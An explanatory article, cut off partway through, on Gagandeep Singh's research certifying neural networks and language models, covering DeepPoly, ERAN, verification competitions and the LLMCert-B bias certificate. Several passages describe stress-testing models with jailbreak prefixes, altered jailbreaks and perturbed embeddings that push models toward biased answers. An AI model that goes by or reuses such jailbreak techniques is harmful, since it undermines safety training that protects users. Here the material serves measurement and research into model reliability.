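# Gagandeep Singh's research on certifying neural networks and language models

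## Who is Gagandeep Singh, and what does it mean to certify a neural network?

Gagandeep Singh is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (UIUC) who works on formal guarantees for neural networks. A formal guarantee is a statement about how a network will behave, backed by a mathematical argument rather than test results alone. During his doctorate at ETH Zurich, he helped build DeepPoly and ERAN, tools that prove that a network answers correctly on every input in a small region. By the end of 2023, his group was also working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. For these models, the group mostly uses a random sample of a model's answers to compute a bound on how often it behaves well instead.

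### From program analysis to neural networks

Singh analyzed ordinary software before he turned to neural networks. He earned a bachelor's degree at IIT Patna in India in 2012 and a master's at ETH in 2014, then finished his doctorate at ETH in 2020. According to *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award* (Seidlitz, 2021), Martin Vechev advised him on programming languages and formal methods, the field that uses proof to establish what a program can and cannot do, and Markus Püschel advised him on fast algorithms.

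Singh first worked on abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by computing with simple shapes that enclose all the values its variables could take. Polyhedra enclose these values very precisely, but for some forty years researchers had thought them too slow to be practical. Singh's method splits the variables into smaller groups while the analysis runs, so the slow computation never has to handle all of them at once. His software library, ELINA, was orders of magnitude faster than the best existing polyhedra library.

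Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) point out in the monograph *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that a trained network is also a program. It is an unusual program, typically with no loops and a huge number of nonlinear steps, and the shapes that work for ordinary software suit it badly. The second half of Singh's thesis supplied new shapes, including DeepPoly, and ERAN, a verifier that computes with them. In 2021, SIGPLAN, the programming languages group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), gave the thesis its dissertation award, jointly with Ralf Jung's thesis on the Rust language. The 2021 citation on SIGPLAN's *John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award* page describes ERAN as the state of the art in neural network certification at the time.

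Singh joined UIUC in the fall of 2021, when he was also affiliated with VMware Research. The Siebel School's *Gagandeep Singh* page, which includes news up to July 2026, still lists him as an assistant professor. He leads the FOCAL (Formally Certified Automation and Learning) Lab.

### What a network computes, and what a test set misses

A neural network is a function, usually written f, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a greyscale image. The first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with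 the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on a large set of labelled examples are mostly right.

A large language model is a neural network that processes text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given tokens t₁, …, tₖ, the model computes P[tₖ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₖ], the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it and runs the model again until the response is complete. If the pick is random, the same prompt can lead to many different responses.

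Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a test set, examples they held back from training. A network with high test accuracy can still fail on inputs very similar to those examples. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err, such as brightening selected pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Language models are similarly vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are strings of text that get past a model's safety training when placed in front of a question.

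A test set cannot rule out such inputs because there are too many possible inputs to try. If each pixel in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can stay the same, go one step brighter or go one step darker, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, more than 10³⁷⁴, all close to the original. For text, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) count about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts for a model that accepts 2,000 tokens in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. Singh and colleagues warn in their monograph that the untested inputs can include ones that occur often once the network is in use.

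Language models are also hard to evaluate because their developers train them on so much public text that it may include the test questions, in which case a good score partly measures memory. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2024) raise this problem in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs*. They also cite benchmark studies that contradict each other, some finding that larger models cope well with noise and others that it distracts them. Singh told Adams (2024), a university writer, in *Keeping chatbots free of biases* that safe answers on a small set of benchmark inputs do not guarantee acceptable answers in the varied situations of real use.

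### Specifications, proofs and failure rates

A proof about untested inputs starts with a specification, which states which inputs the proof covers and what counts as correct behaviour on them. In the monograph, a specification consists of a precondition φ, which defines the set of inputs, and a postcondition ψ, which defines the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network f maps every input in φ to an output in ψ, written f(φ) ⊆ ψ.

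The most studied specification is local robustness. Given an image x that the network classifies correctly and a distance ε, the network is locally robust at x if it assigns the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. Other kinds of distance work too. In the monograph's example, the network must still classify a picture of a car as a "car" after a rotation of up to d degrees.

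Such a proof is local, meaning that it covers only inputs close to one picture. A global specification, one not tied to any particular test image, would be more useful, but nobody knows how to write a formula over pixel values that picks out all pictures of cars. Robustness also differs from accuracy. A classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but useless, as Singh and colleagues note, so developers need to measure both.

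A certificate is a stated guarantee about a model's behaviour. A verifier, which issues certificates, is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify every true property of the kind it handles. A safety argument requires soundness. Completeness is hard to achieve on large networks because deciding local robustness for ordinary ReLU networks is NP-complete, so in practice no known algorithm stays fast on all of them. Most verifiers that scale are therefore sound but incomplete. If one fails to certify a network, the network may be unsafe, or the verifier may be too imprecise to prove it safe.

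Suppose a network makes two copies of a number between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each copy must allow for any result from −1 to 1, which is too crude to prove that the result stays below 0.5. Tracking the relation between the copies would fix this but take more computing time, and much of the design work in this field goes into choosing which relations to track.

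Suppose a classifier for road signs correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign, and the specification covers every image that differs from the photograph by at most 2 percent in the brightness of any pixel. A deterministic certificate is a proof that the classifier labels all of these images "stop sign". An attacker who can change each pixel's brightness by at most 2 percent therefore cannot make the classifier mislabel the photograph, however long they search.

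A statistical certificate for the same classifier requires first choosing a probability distribution over the region, such as one that changes each pixel by a random amount within the 2 percent. Someone then draws 1,000 images independently from that distribution and counts the errors. If there are none, the Clopper-Pearson interval, a conservative formula that Singh's group uses, puts the failure rate between 0 and 0.37 percent with 95 percent confidence. This means that if the procedure were repeated many times, the interval would contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

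That interval applies to untested images too, but it only bounds how common failures are among them. If one image in a million fools the classifier, 1,000 random draws will nearly always miss it and the certificate will still be true, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it.

But if the region contains even one failure, the failure rate is more informative than deterministic verification. A sound verifier can never certify such a region, so it gives the same answer for a network that fails on one image in a billion as for one that fails on half of them.

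### Why the group changed its guarantee for language models

Singh's group gives two practical reasons for not applying its older verifiers to language models. First, a verifier such as ERAN needs a network's weights to push its shapes through layer by layer, and the companies behind models like GPT-4 do not release them. Second, every enclosing shape is a little too large, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. On a very large model, the final shape covers both good and bad outputs, so the result is inconclusive.

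Singh told Seidlitz (2023), in *Singh Ready to Prove Deep Neural Networks Can Be Safe and Reliable*, that in five years the best verifiers had gone from handling networks of a few hundred neurons to handling up to a million. Language models with billions of weights were still far too large to verify, and they also contain specialised nonlinear operations that the shapes enclose poorly.

The third reason would hold even with perfect tools. The first version of the group's bias paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), calls it "futile" to check that a model's responses are fair on all inputs, because prompts vary so much that some will always produce a biased answer. Chaudhary, Jain and Singh similarly argue that anyone can construct an example on which a model fails at comprehension, and that one such example voids a yes-or-no certificate. On this view,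 the useful question is how likely a model is to behave well on a stated distribution of prompts.

This third argument is the most important, but it is less secure than the papers suggest. It rests on a long run of successful attacks rather than a theorem, and it depends on how broad the specification is. Any current model surely violates "Never gives a biased answer, whatever the prompt" on some prompts, but a model might meet a narrow requirement on every prompt in a narrow set, and a proof of that would still be worth having.

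The group considered two intermediate options. Randomized smoothing, an older technique, runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers, without needing access to the weights. However, its guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original model that people use, and the smoothed model takes orders of magnitude more computation to run. The other option is to compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of good behaviour without sampling, but the available methods were computationally demanding and required access to the weights.

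That leaves sampling, which needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates describe average-case behaviour, since nobody has shown that the prompts they sample are the worst ones.

The change is not total, since the group has gone back to deterministic methods for some properties, though these still bound a probability. In *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, the seminar's organiser, Lummis (2026), includes *BEAVER: An Efficient Deterministic LLM Verifier* in the reading list for Singh's talk. In *Lumos* (2025), another of the lab's projects, a tool also called BEAVER takes a prompt and returns lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model will not reveal private information.

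### Aims, current work and funding

On his website, Singh describes his goal as "systematic and theoretically principled approaches (as opposed to 'IT WORKS')" to building computer systems with guarantees about their behaviour and safety. The capitals are his. He is criticising a habit in machine learning of accepting a method because it did well in experiments, without explaining when it will stop doing well.

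In a 2021 conference profile, Singh named autonomous vehicles, robots and healthcare devices as the targets of his long-term work. By June 2026 his target was the most capable general models. In *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a keynote at the PLDI conference on programming languages, Singh (2026) set out to rebut the view that formal methods are too rigid, too complex or too slow for such systems. In his abstract for the May seminar, he went further, calling formal verification a "necessary foundation" for trustworthy systems, and said it needs sustained and substantial investment.

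He also claims that his methods generalise with stronger guarantees than benchmarking or red teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its faults. The claim is fair for benchmarking, provided that the stated distribution of prompts resembles the use one cares about. Red teaming looks for the worst case, whereas a sampled certificate measures how often the model fails, so the two are not directly comparable and a developer would want both.

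The keynote divides the lab's work on these models into certifying them, guiding what they generate and training them. The certification work includes LLMCert-B for social bias, LLMCert-C for comprehension and C3LLM for dangerous answers in multi-turn conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) presents C3LLM. *Lumos* extends certification to whole systems built around language models. The best-known work on guiding generation is SynCode, which restricts a model's output to text that obeys a formal grammar, such as a programming language's. Other members of the lab work on reinforcement learning, wireless systems and mathematical proof, and one of Singh's doctoral students, Calvin Xu, won a 2026 competition in computer-checked theorem proving.

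Singh also continues to work on neural network verification in the older sense, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds part of that work. He won an NSF CAREER award in February 2023 for a project on reusing proofs. He told Seidlitz that existing verifiers start from scratch for every new pair of network and specification, while a company developing a network may need hundreds of thousands of such runs. The lab is still studying how much reuse can save, and Singh's Researchr profile lists a 2026 conference paper among his publications titled *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*.

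Google gave Singh a Research Scholar Award later in 2023 for work on networks that are accurate, efficient and provably robust. In an interview for *Google Research Scholar Award Proves Singh is on the Verge of Advancing* (Seidlitz, 2023), he explained that these three aims conflict and that earlier methods had balanced only two at a time. His group also lists a research grant from Open Philanthropy and fellowships from Qualcomm and Bloomberg. Singh and Jeremy Riel of the University of Illinois Chicago lead a working group at the university system's Institute of Government and Public Affairs (IGPA). Its current priority, according to IGPA's *Science And Technology* page, is research to inform AI policy in Illinois.

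Amazon has given Singh several research awards, and the Amazon-Illinois centre for conversational AI paid for the work on bias. Amazon researchers also helped define that problem mathematically and co-authored the resulting paper. Two of them, Qian Hu and Rahul Gupta, also co-authored the C3LLM paper on conversational risk.

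## How do DeepPoly and ERAN prove that a network is robust, and where do they fail?

*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, a method for proving local robustness across a whole region of inputs at once. For each neuron, meaning each number that a layer computes, DeepPoly calculates bounds that hold for every input in the region. If the final bounds show that the correct class always gets the highest score, the network is robust in that region. ERAN (ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks) includes DeepPoly and several related methods, some faster and some more precise.

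### How DeepPoly bounds a neuron

DeepPoly splits each neuron into two steps, a weighted sum and a ReLU. For the result of each step, it stores a numeric interval and two linear bounds, one lower and one upper, in terms of earlier neurons. The weighted sum is already linear, so both of its linear bounds are the sum itself.

The ReLU is where precision gets lost. Suppose its input x lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns x, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0, so DeepPoly is exact in both cases. If the range crosses zero, the graph of the ReLU has a bend in it, and no straight line matches it. DeepPoly's upper bound is then the line that joins the two ends of the graph:

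ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The lines y = 0 and y = x both lie below the graph. DeepPoly picks the one that encloses less area with the upper line, so it uses y = 0 when u ≤ −l and y = x otherwise. Keeping both would give a tighter approximation, but a sum of p such neurons could then have 2ᵖ different lower bounds, which is too many for a real network.

DeepPoly uses back-substitution to bound the highest value of a weighted sum. It replaces each neuron in the sum with that neuron's linear bound (the upper one if its weight is positive, the lower one if negative) and repeats this layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. Terms that depend on the same input can then cancel, which they could not do if DeepPoly plugged in the neurons' numeric intervals at the start. Back-substitution takes the most computation. In the worst case, doubling the width of every layer multiplies the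 work for the whole network by about eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by about four.

### A worked example

Part of the example network in the DeepPoly paper computes ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), where the inputs a and b each lie in [−1, 1]. The output's true maximum is 2, which it reaches whenever a = 1.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the range of each value. Both a + b and a − b lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU lies in [0, 2] and the output is at most 4. That bound is sound but loose, because a + b and a − b cannot both equal 2.

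In DeepPoly, l = −2 and u = 2 for both ReLUs, so the upper line is half the input plus 1. Back-substitution gives

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b) ≤ ½(a + b) + 1 + ½(a − b) + 1 = a + 2

The b terms cancel, and since a is at most 1, the output is at most 3. This bound is sound and tighter than 4. Suppose the specification requires the output never to exceed 2.5. The network satisfies this, but DeepPoly cannot prove it because its upper bound is 3.

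For a classifier, DeepPoly applies the same substitution to the difference between two scores. In the paper's full example, the first score lies in [1, 5.5] and the second in [0, 2]. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which score is higher. Back-substituting the difference shows that the first score is at least 1 higher for every input in the region, so the classifier always picks the first class. With ten classes, DeepPoly has to prove that nine such differences are positive.

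### What DeepPoly could certify in 2019

Singh and his co-authors tested DeepPoly on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took the first 100 test images from each and kept those the network classified correctly. They measured the perturbation size ε on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

On a fully connected MNIST network with 1,810 hidden neurons and ε = 0.01, DeepPoly certified 69 percent of the images, against 46 percent for DeepZ, the group's verifier from the year before. DeepPoly was also up to four times faster on that network. With tanh, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, DeepPoly certified 94 percent at ε = 0.015, while DeepZ certified 1 percent. The largest networks were convolutional, in which each neuron reads only a small patch of the previous layer.

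| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | Certified by DeepZ | Certified by DeepPoly | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
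| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly took three to ten times as long as DeepZ on these networks, because DeepZ makes better use of their sparse connections. It was not much more precise than DeepZ until the perturbations got large. The paper describes DeepPoly as always more precise than its competitors on these benchmarks. That is slightly too strong given the second row, although one percentage point here is about one image.

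In the paper's most novel result, DeepPoly proved that a network with 610 hidden neurons gives one image of the digit 3 the same label when every pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image then turns by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. A single set of pixel ranges covering all those rotations was too loose because it also included many images that no rotation produces. The proof succeeded after the researchers cut the range of angles into 220 slices of half a degree and computed each slice's pixel ranges from 300 smaller pieces, and it took about eight minutes. Nobody had proved robustness to this kind of rotation before, but the result covers only one image on a small network.

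### What the rest of ERAN adds

DeepZ, the fast option for convolutional networks, uses shapes called zonotopes. It represents each neuron's value as a central number plus multiples of noise terms that range from −1 to 1. Neurons share these terms, which lets DeepZ track how they depend on each other. When a ReLU's input range crosses zero, DeepZ encloses the ReLU's graph over that range in a parallelogram and adds a new noise term. The parallelogram includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output.

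One way to reduce this excess is to narrow the ranges during the analysis. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) does this with mixed integer linear programming (MILP), an exact optimisation method that can represent either/or choices, such as whether a ReLU is on or off. For a selected neuron, the solver searches for the true minimum and maximum, given all the layers before it. If the narrowed range no longer crosses zero, the next ReLU step becomes exact.

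MILP gets much slower in deeper layers, so their tool, RefineZono, switches to ordinary linear programming there. Linear programming replaces each on/off choice with a triangle formed by the upper line and both lower lines, 0 and x. On a network with nine layers of 200 neurons each, RefineZono took 14 minutes to verify images that a rival MILP method had not finished after several days. RefinePoly applies the same kind of correction to DeepPoly.

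The triangle is the tightest convex shape that encloses a single ReLU, but it does not improve the bound in the worked example. At a = 1 and b = 0, both ReLUs receive 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5, so the bound on the sum is still 3. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape, using only its input range, has the same limit.

To get past it, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, enclosed several ReLUs together. Their verifier, kPoly, first bounds sums and differences of the inputs to a group of ReLUs, and then computes the tightest convex shape for the whole group. For the two ReLUs in the example, the joint shape adds this constraint:

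2·ReLU(a + b) + 2·ReLU(a − b) − (a + b) − (a − b) ≤ 2

This simplifies to an output of at most a + 1. The output is therefore at most 2, its true maximum, which proves the claim about 2.5.

Analyzing ReLUs in groups can make the output bounds far tighter. On the network with nine layers of 200 neurons, at ε = 0.015, treating ReLUs in pairs shrank the volume of the final box of possible outputs from about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.1 × 10⁷, and groups of three shrank it to 3.0 × 10⁵. Larger groups also take much more computation, because a group of k ReLUs has 2ᵏ on/off combinations and the work for each can grow exponentially with k. kPoly therefore builds larger groups out of overlapping small ones.

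PRIMA (2022) extends this idea. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, which developed ERAN, gives results for groups of three in the tool's documentation. On the same network and ε, PRIMA certified 624 of the 950 MNIST images that the network classified correctly, taking an average of 395 seconds per image. At most 911 of the 950 could be robust, so 287 remain undecided.

GPUPoly speeds up DeepPoly's calculation by running it on graphics processors, so it can handle much larger networks, but its bounds are as loose as DeepPoly's. One of the networks that come with ERAN has 967,000 neurons.

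### Where the proofs run out

The excess also compounds from layer to layer. Wide bounds in one layer make more of the next layer's neurons appear to cross zero, and each of those neurons adds its own excess, so layers with more neurons tend to add more. But a larger network can be easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.001, DeepPoly certified 53 percent of images on a nine-layer network with 1,810 neurons but 84 percent on a seven-layer network with 7,178.

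Splitting the problem into cases avoids this loss of precision. In the worked example, each ReLU is either on or off, which gives four cases. The output is linear within each case, and its maximum over all four is 2. This approach, called branch and bound, can settle any question about a ReLU network given enough time, but n undecided neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases.

Certified training changes the network instead of the verifier. The training program computes bounds over a region around each example and adjusts the weights until the correct class scores highest throughout that region. DiffAI, one such program, trained all the networks in the table above. PRIMA's results on a DiffAI-trained MNIST network show the benefit. At an ε of 0.3, only 29 of 929 images stayed undecided, and each image took about 15 seconds. That ε is twenty times larger than in the test with 287 undecided images.

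Certified training still lowers accuracy considerably. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for some of the best certifiably robust image classifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image may change by up to 2/255, the best of them classifies 83.5 percent of test images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0 percent. At 8/255, the corresponding network's figures are 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95 percent of these images right. Even with certified training and up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 5 percent of cases.

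A more basic objection is that the certified regions are tiny. In one benchmark from the 2026 competition, which concerns an indoor robot's camera, the regions cover movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A proof that the robot still recognises a chair after such a movement is no evidence that it would recognise the chair from across the room. Pixel-by-pixel regions are also too small, because fog or an unusual angle changes an image far more than any ε in this section.

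In response, the group has certified networks against more realistic changes, such as rotations and smooth distortions of an image, but each region still surrounds an individual picture. Deterministic verification is more convincing where the inputs have a direct physical meaning. The ACAS Xu networks, which generate turn advice to help aircraft avoid collisions, each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft. An engineer can specify a range of encounters with those five numbers, and ERAN could prove or disprove all ten standard properties, in average times of between 1 and 111 seconds.

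Rounding errors can also make a proof false. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a bound that should be slightly below zero can come out slightly above it. DeepPoly guards against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. However, ETH Zurich's SRI Lab says that the linear and mixed integer solver in RefineZono and RefinePoly is not sound under floating-point arithmetic. ERAN's most precise modes therefore give a slightly weaker guarantee than plain DeepPoly. The difference hardly matters when a bound is far from zero, but the extra precision is most useful when the bound is close to zero, which is also when rounding errors matter most.

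### ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN

ERAN is no longer the state of the art. The leading verifier is alpha-beta-CROWN, which a team led by Huan Zhang, also at UIUC, began developing in 2020, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*. In 2021 it had the highest total score at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, and also placed first in a benchmark category named "eran" (VNN-COMP, 2021). *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) lists it as the winner every year through 2025, and it won again in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not rank ERAN, and ERAN did not enter in 2026.

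DeepPoly's central idea has lasted better than the software. Alpha-beta-CROWN also gives each neuron linear bounds and pushes them through the network. For a ReLU whose input range crosses zero, any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. DeepPoly tries only 0 and 1, whereas the "alpha" part of alpha-beta-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest final result. The "beta" part builds the constraints from branch and bound into the same calculation, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. In the worked example, better lower slopes would not improve the bound of 3, because it uses only upper lines, but branching would reduce it to 2.

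In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 2,344 points in the main track. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 percent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry with optimised slopes but no branching proved only 544 properties, though it also ran without a graphics processor and entered fewer benchmarks. The 94 percent figure somewhat overstates how capable the field is, because the competing teams vote on which benchmarks count.

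Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, and the French verifier PyRAT came third. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds, MILP and branch and bound, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. Building a competitive verifier from published ideas has evidently become much easier, which makes it more important to know whether a new verifier is sound.

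### Checking the verifier

Verifiers have bugs like any other software. In the 2026 results, Ladner and colleagues list answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample: 94 from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, 58 from nnenum, another verifier, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. The competition includes problems designed to expose such faults. Some have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, so a verifier that reports one of these problems as safe must have a bug. But passing such tests does not prove a verifier sound, for the same reason that a test set cannot prove a network robust.

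Singh and his co-authors proved DeepPoly's rules sound by hand. For the upper line, they had to show that u(x − l)/(u − l) is never below ReLU(x) when l < 0 < u. If x is negative, the ReLU is 0 and the line is at least 0, because x ≥ l. If x is positive, the inequality reduces to x ≤ u, which is assumed. Each new rule needs its own proof, and rules for more complicated operations are easier to get wrong.

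ProveSound, which Singh's group published in 2025, automates these proofs. A developer writes the verifier's rules in ConstraintFlow, a compact language the group designed for this purpose. ProveSound then builds a symbolic network, in which the weights, neuron values and bounds are unknowns rather than specific numbers. It uses a solver to check whether the bounds could be correct before a step and wrong after it. If the solver proves this is impossible, the rule is sound for all the networks that the symbolic one represents. If someone mistyped the upper line as u(x + l)/(u − l), the solver could refute it with x = u, where the line falls below the ReLU.

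These checks cover only the mathematics of the rules. A sound rule can still produce a false proof if the verifier rounds numbers incorrectly, loads the network incorrectly or has a bug in its separately written code for graphics processors. A sound rule can also be useless. For example, a rule that bounds every neuron between minus and plus infinity would pass the checks. Neither tool can check whether the specification describes the failures that matter.

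ACT, another 2026 entrant, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the resulting values with the bounds it computed, which can catch coding errors that a proof about the rules would miss. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every "safe" answer. A much simpler program could then check each proof, so users would no longer have to trust the verifier that produced it.

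## How does the group certify bias in language models, and what does the certificate guarantee?

LLMCert-B is the group's method for measuring how often a language model treats people differently because of the demographic group a prompt mentions. Chaudhary and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025. The certificate bounds, with 95 percent confidence, the probability that a program called a bias detector finds no bias in the model's answers.

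### Counterfactual prompt sets

Suppose one prompt asks a model to finish a sentence about a male engineer, and another asks it to finish the same sentence about a female engineer. These form a counterfactual prompt set, whose prompts differ only in the group they name. Each prompt Pᵢ combines a shared part X with an attribute Aᵢ that names a group. The set must name at least two groups, and the group should not affect the answer, so an unbiased model would answer Pᵢ just as it would answer X alone.

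The last condition rules out questions where the answer should depend on the demographic group. The paper's example is how to prepare for becoming a parent, where men and women may need different advice. No program checks this condition, so whoever writes the specification has to judge whether a question meets it.

Bias in this sense is a relational property, because it depends on several answers together. Calling a female engineer "conscientious" looks harmless until the same model calls the male engineer "brilliant". The certified quantity is therefore a probability over whole sets of prompts:

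C(Δ, D, L) = Pr[D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0], where the set {P₁, …, Pₛ} is a random draw from Δ

Here Δ is the chosen distribution of prompt sets, L is the language model and D is the bias detector, which returns 0 if it finds no bias.

### From prompts to an interval

The user first chooses Δ. In the group's experiments, Δ starts from one pair of prompts, such as the two about the engineer, and a generator puts the same random prefix in front of both. LLMCert-B draws 50 prefixes independently, sends the two prompts from each draw to the model separately, and runs the detector on the two answers. Each draw passes or fails. One certificate takes a minute or two.

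Because the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the passes behave like heads in repeated tosses of a weighted coin. The Clopper-Pearson method computes the interval of pass rates compatible with the number of passes. If k of n draws pass, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which k or more passes would have a probability of 2.5 percent. The upper end is the rate at which k or fewer passes would have that probability. Together, these two probabilities make up the 5 percent chance of error that a 95 percent confidence level allows.

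If all n draws pass, the upper end is 1 and the lower end p solves pⁿ = 0.025, so

p = 0.025^(1/n)

For 50 draws, p is 0.929, and the interval with no failures is about [0.93, 1]. One failure widens it to about [0.89, 1], and 25 failures give [0.36, 0.64].

Fifty draws can therefore never support a lower bound above 0.93, however good the model is. Solving the formula for n gives n = ln(0.025)/ln(p), the sample size needed for a lower bound of p. If no draw fails, a lower bound of 0.99 requires 368 draws, and 0.999 requires 3,688.

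If no failures turn up, the interval for the failure rate always starts at zero, so it does not show whether failures are rare or impossible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for harmful answers to a single prompt. They search for harmful answers and add up the model's exact probabilities of generating them. The sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. However, the search needs access to the model's internals to steer it, so it cannot be used on closed models.

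The first version of LLMCert-B, from May 2024, reported whether the rate of bias was above or below a tolerable rate set by the user, instead of reporting an interval. The program kept sampling until its interval lay entirely on one side of that rate, or until it reached a maximum number of samples. The published version fixes the number of samples in advance, which is safer. Recomputing a 95 percent interval after every few samples and stopping when it looks decisive gives a wrong answer more than 5 percent of the time, unless the method corrects for the repeated checks.

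Chaudhary and colleagues also checked the formula on simulated data. For each of 11 known pass rates between 0 and 1, they simulated 1,000 sets of 50 draws, and more than 95 percent of the resulting intervals contained the true rate. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not test the quality of the prompts or the detector.

### Results for nine models

For gender bias, the group randomly picked 250 items from the professions section of BOLD, a dataset of unfinished sentences. For racial bias, they used all 48 stereotype statements in the DecodingTrust benchmark. They tested three kinds of prefix: random tokens, altered versions of a known jailbreak, and jailbreaks with perturbed embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They could test the third kind only on the five models with public weights.

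The table gives the results for BOLD. The first two columns are ordinary test scores, showing the share of answers without detected bias with no prefix or with the unaltered jailbreak. The last two are certified bounds averaged over the 250 items, so they are not themselves 95 percent intervals.

| Model | No prefix | Unaltered jailbreak | Altered jailbreaks | Perturbed embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
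| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 0.22–0.42 | 0.30–0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 0.44–0.67 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 0.60–0.83 | – |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.80–0.96 | – |
| Vicuna-7B | 99.9% | 89.4% | 0.90–0.99 | 0.73–0.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.91–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | 0.93–1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.92–1.0 | – |
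| Vicuna-13B | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.93–1.0 | 0.92–1.0 |

Newer models have superseded all nine, so the figures are mainly useful as an illustration of the method.

GPT-4 scored almost perfectly on both ordinary tests, but it gave biased answers noticeably more often when prompted with altered versions of the same jailbreak. On an item about desktop automation, Mistral and Gemini disparaged women, while GPT-4 described men as unmotivated and less efficient. The group found no consistent relation between a model's size and its fairness.

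Random tokens had almost no effect on BOLD. Every model's average lower bound was 0.92 or 0.93 and its average upper bound was 1.0, about the best that 50 draws can produce. The tokens had more effect on DecodingTrust, where the bounds fell to 0.71–0.92 for Vicuna-13B and 0.79–0.96 for Llama-2-7B.

The jailbreak in these tests includes text that encourages biased answers. The low scores therefore measure how well a model resists a request to be biased, and the scores without a prefix better indicate how it behaves without such a request. The group also switched off Gemini's safety filters to test the model's training alone, so Gemini might have done better with them on.

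### What the interval covers

A certificate depends heavily on the chosen distribution. With altered jailbreaks, Mistral's average bounds were 0.22–0.42 on the BOLD items but 0.85–0.99 on DecodingTrust. The items, the wording of the jailbreak and the detector all differed between the two, so the gap doesn't show that Mistral is less biased about race than about gender.

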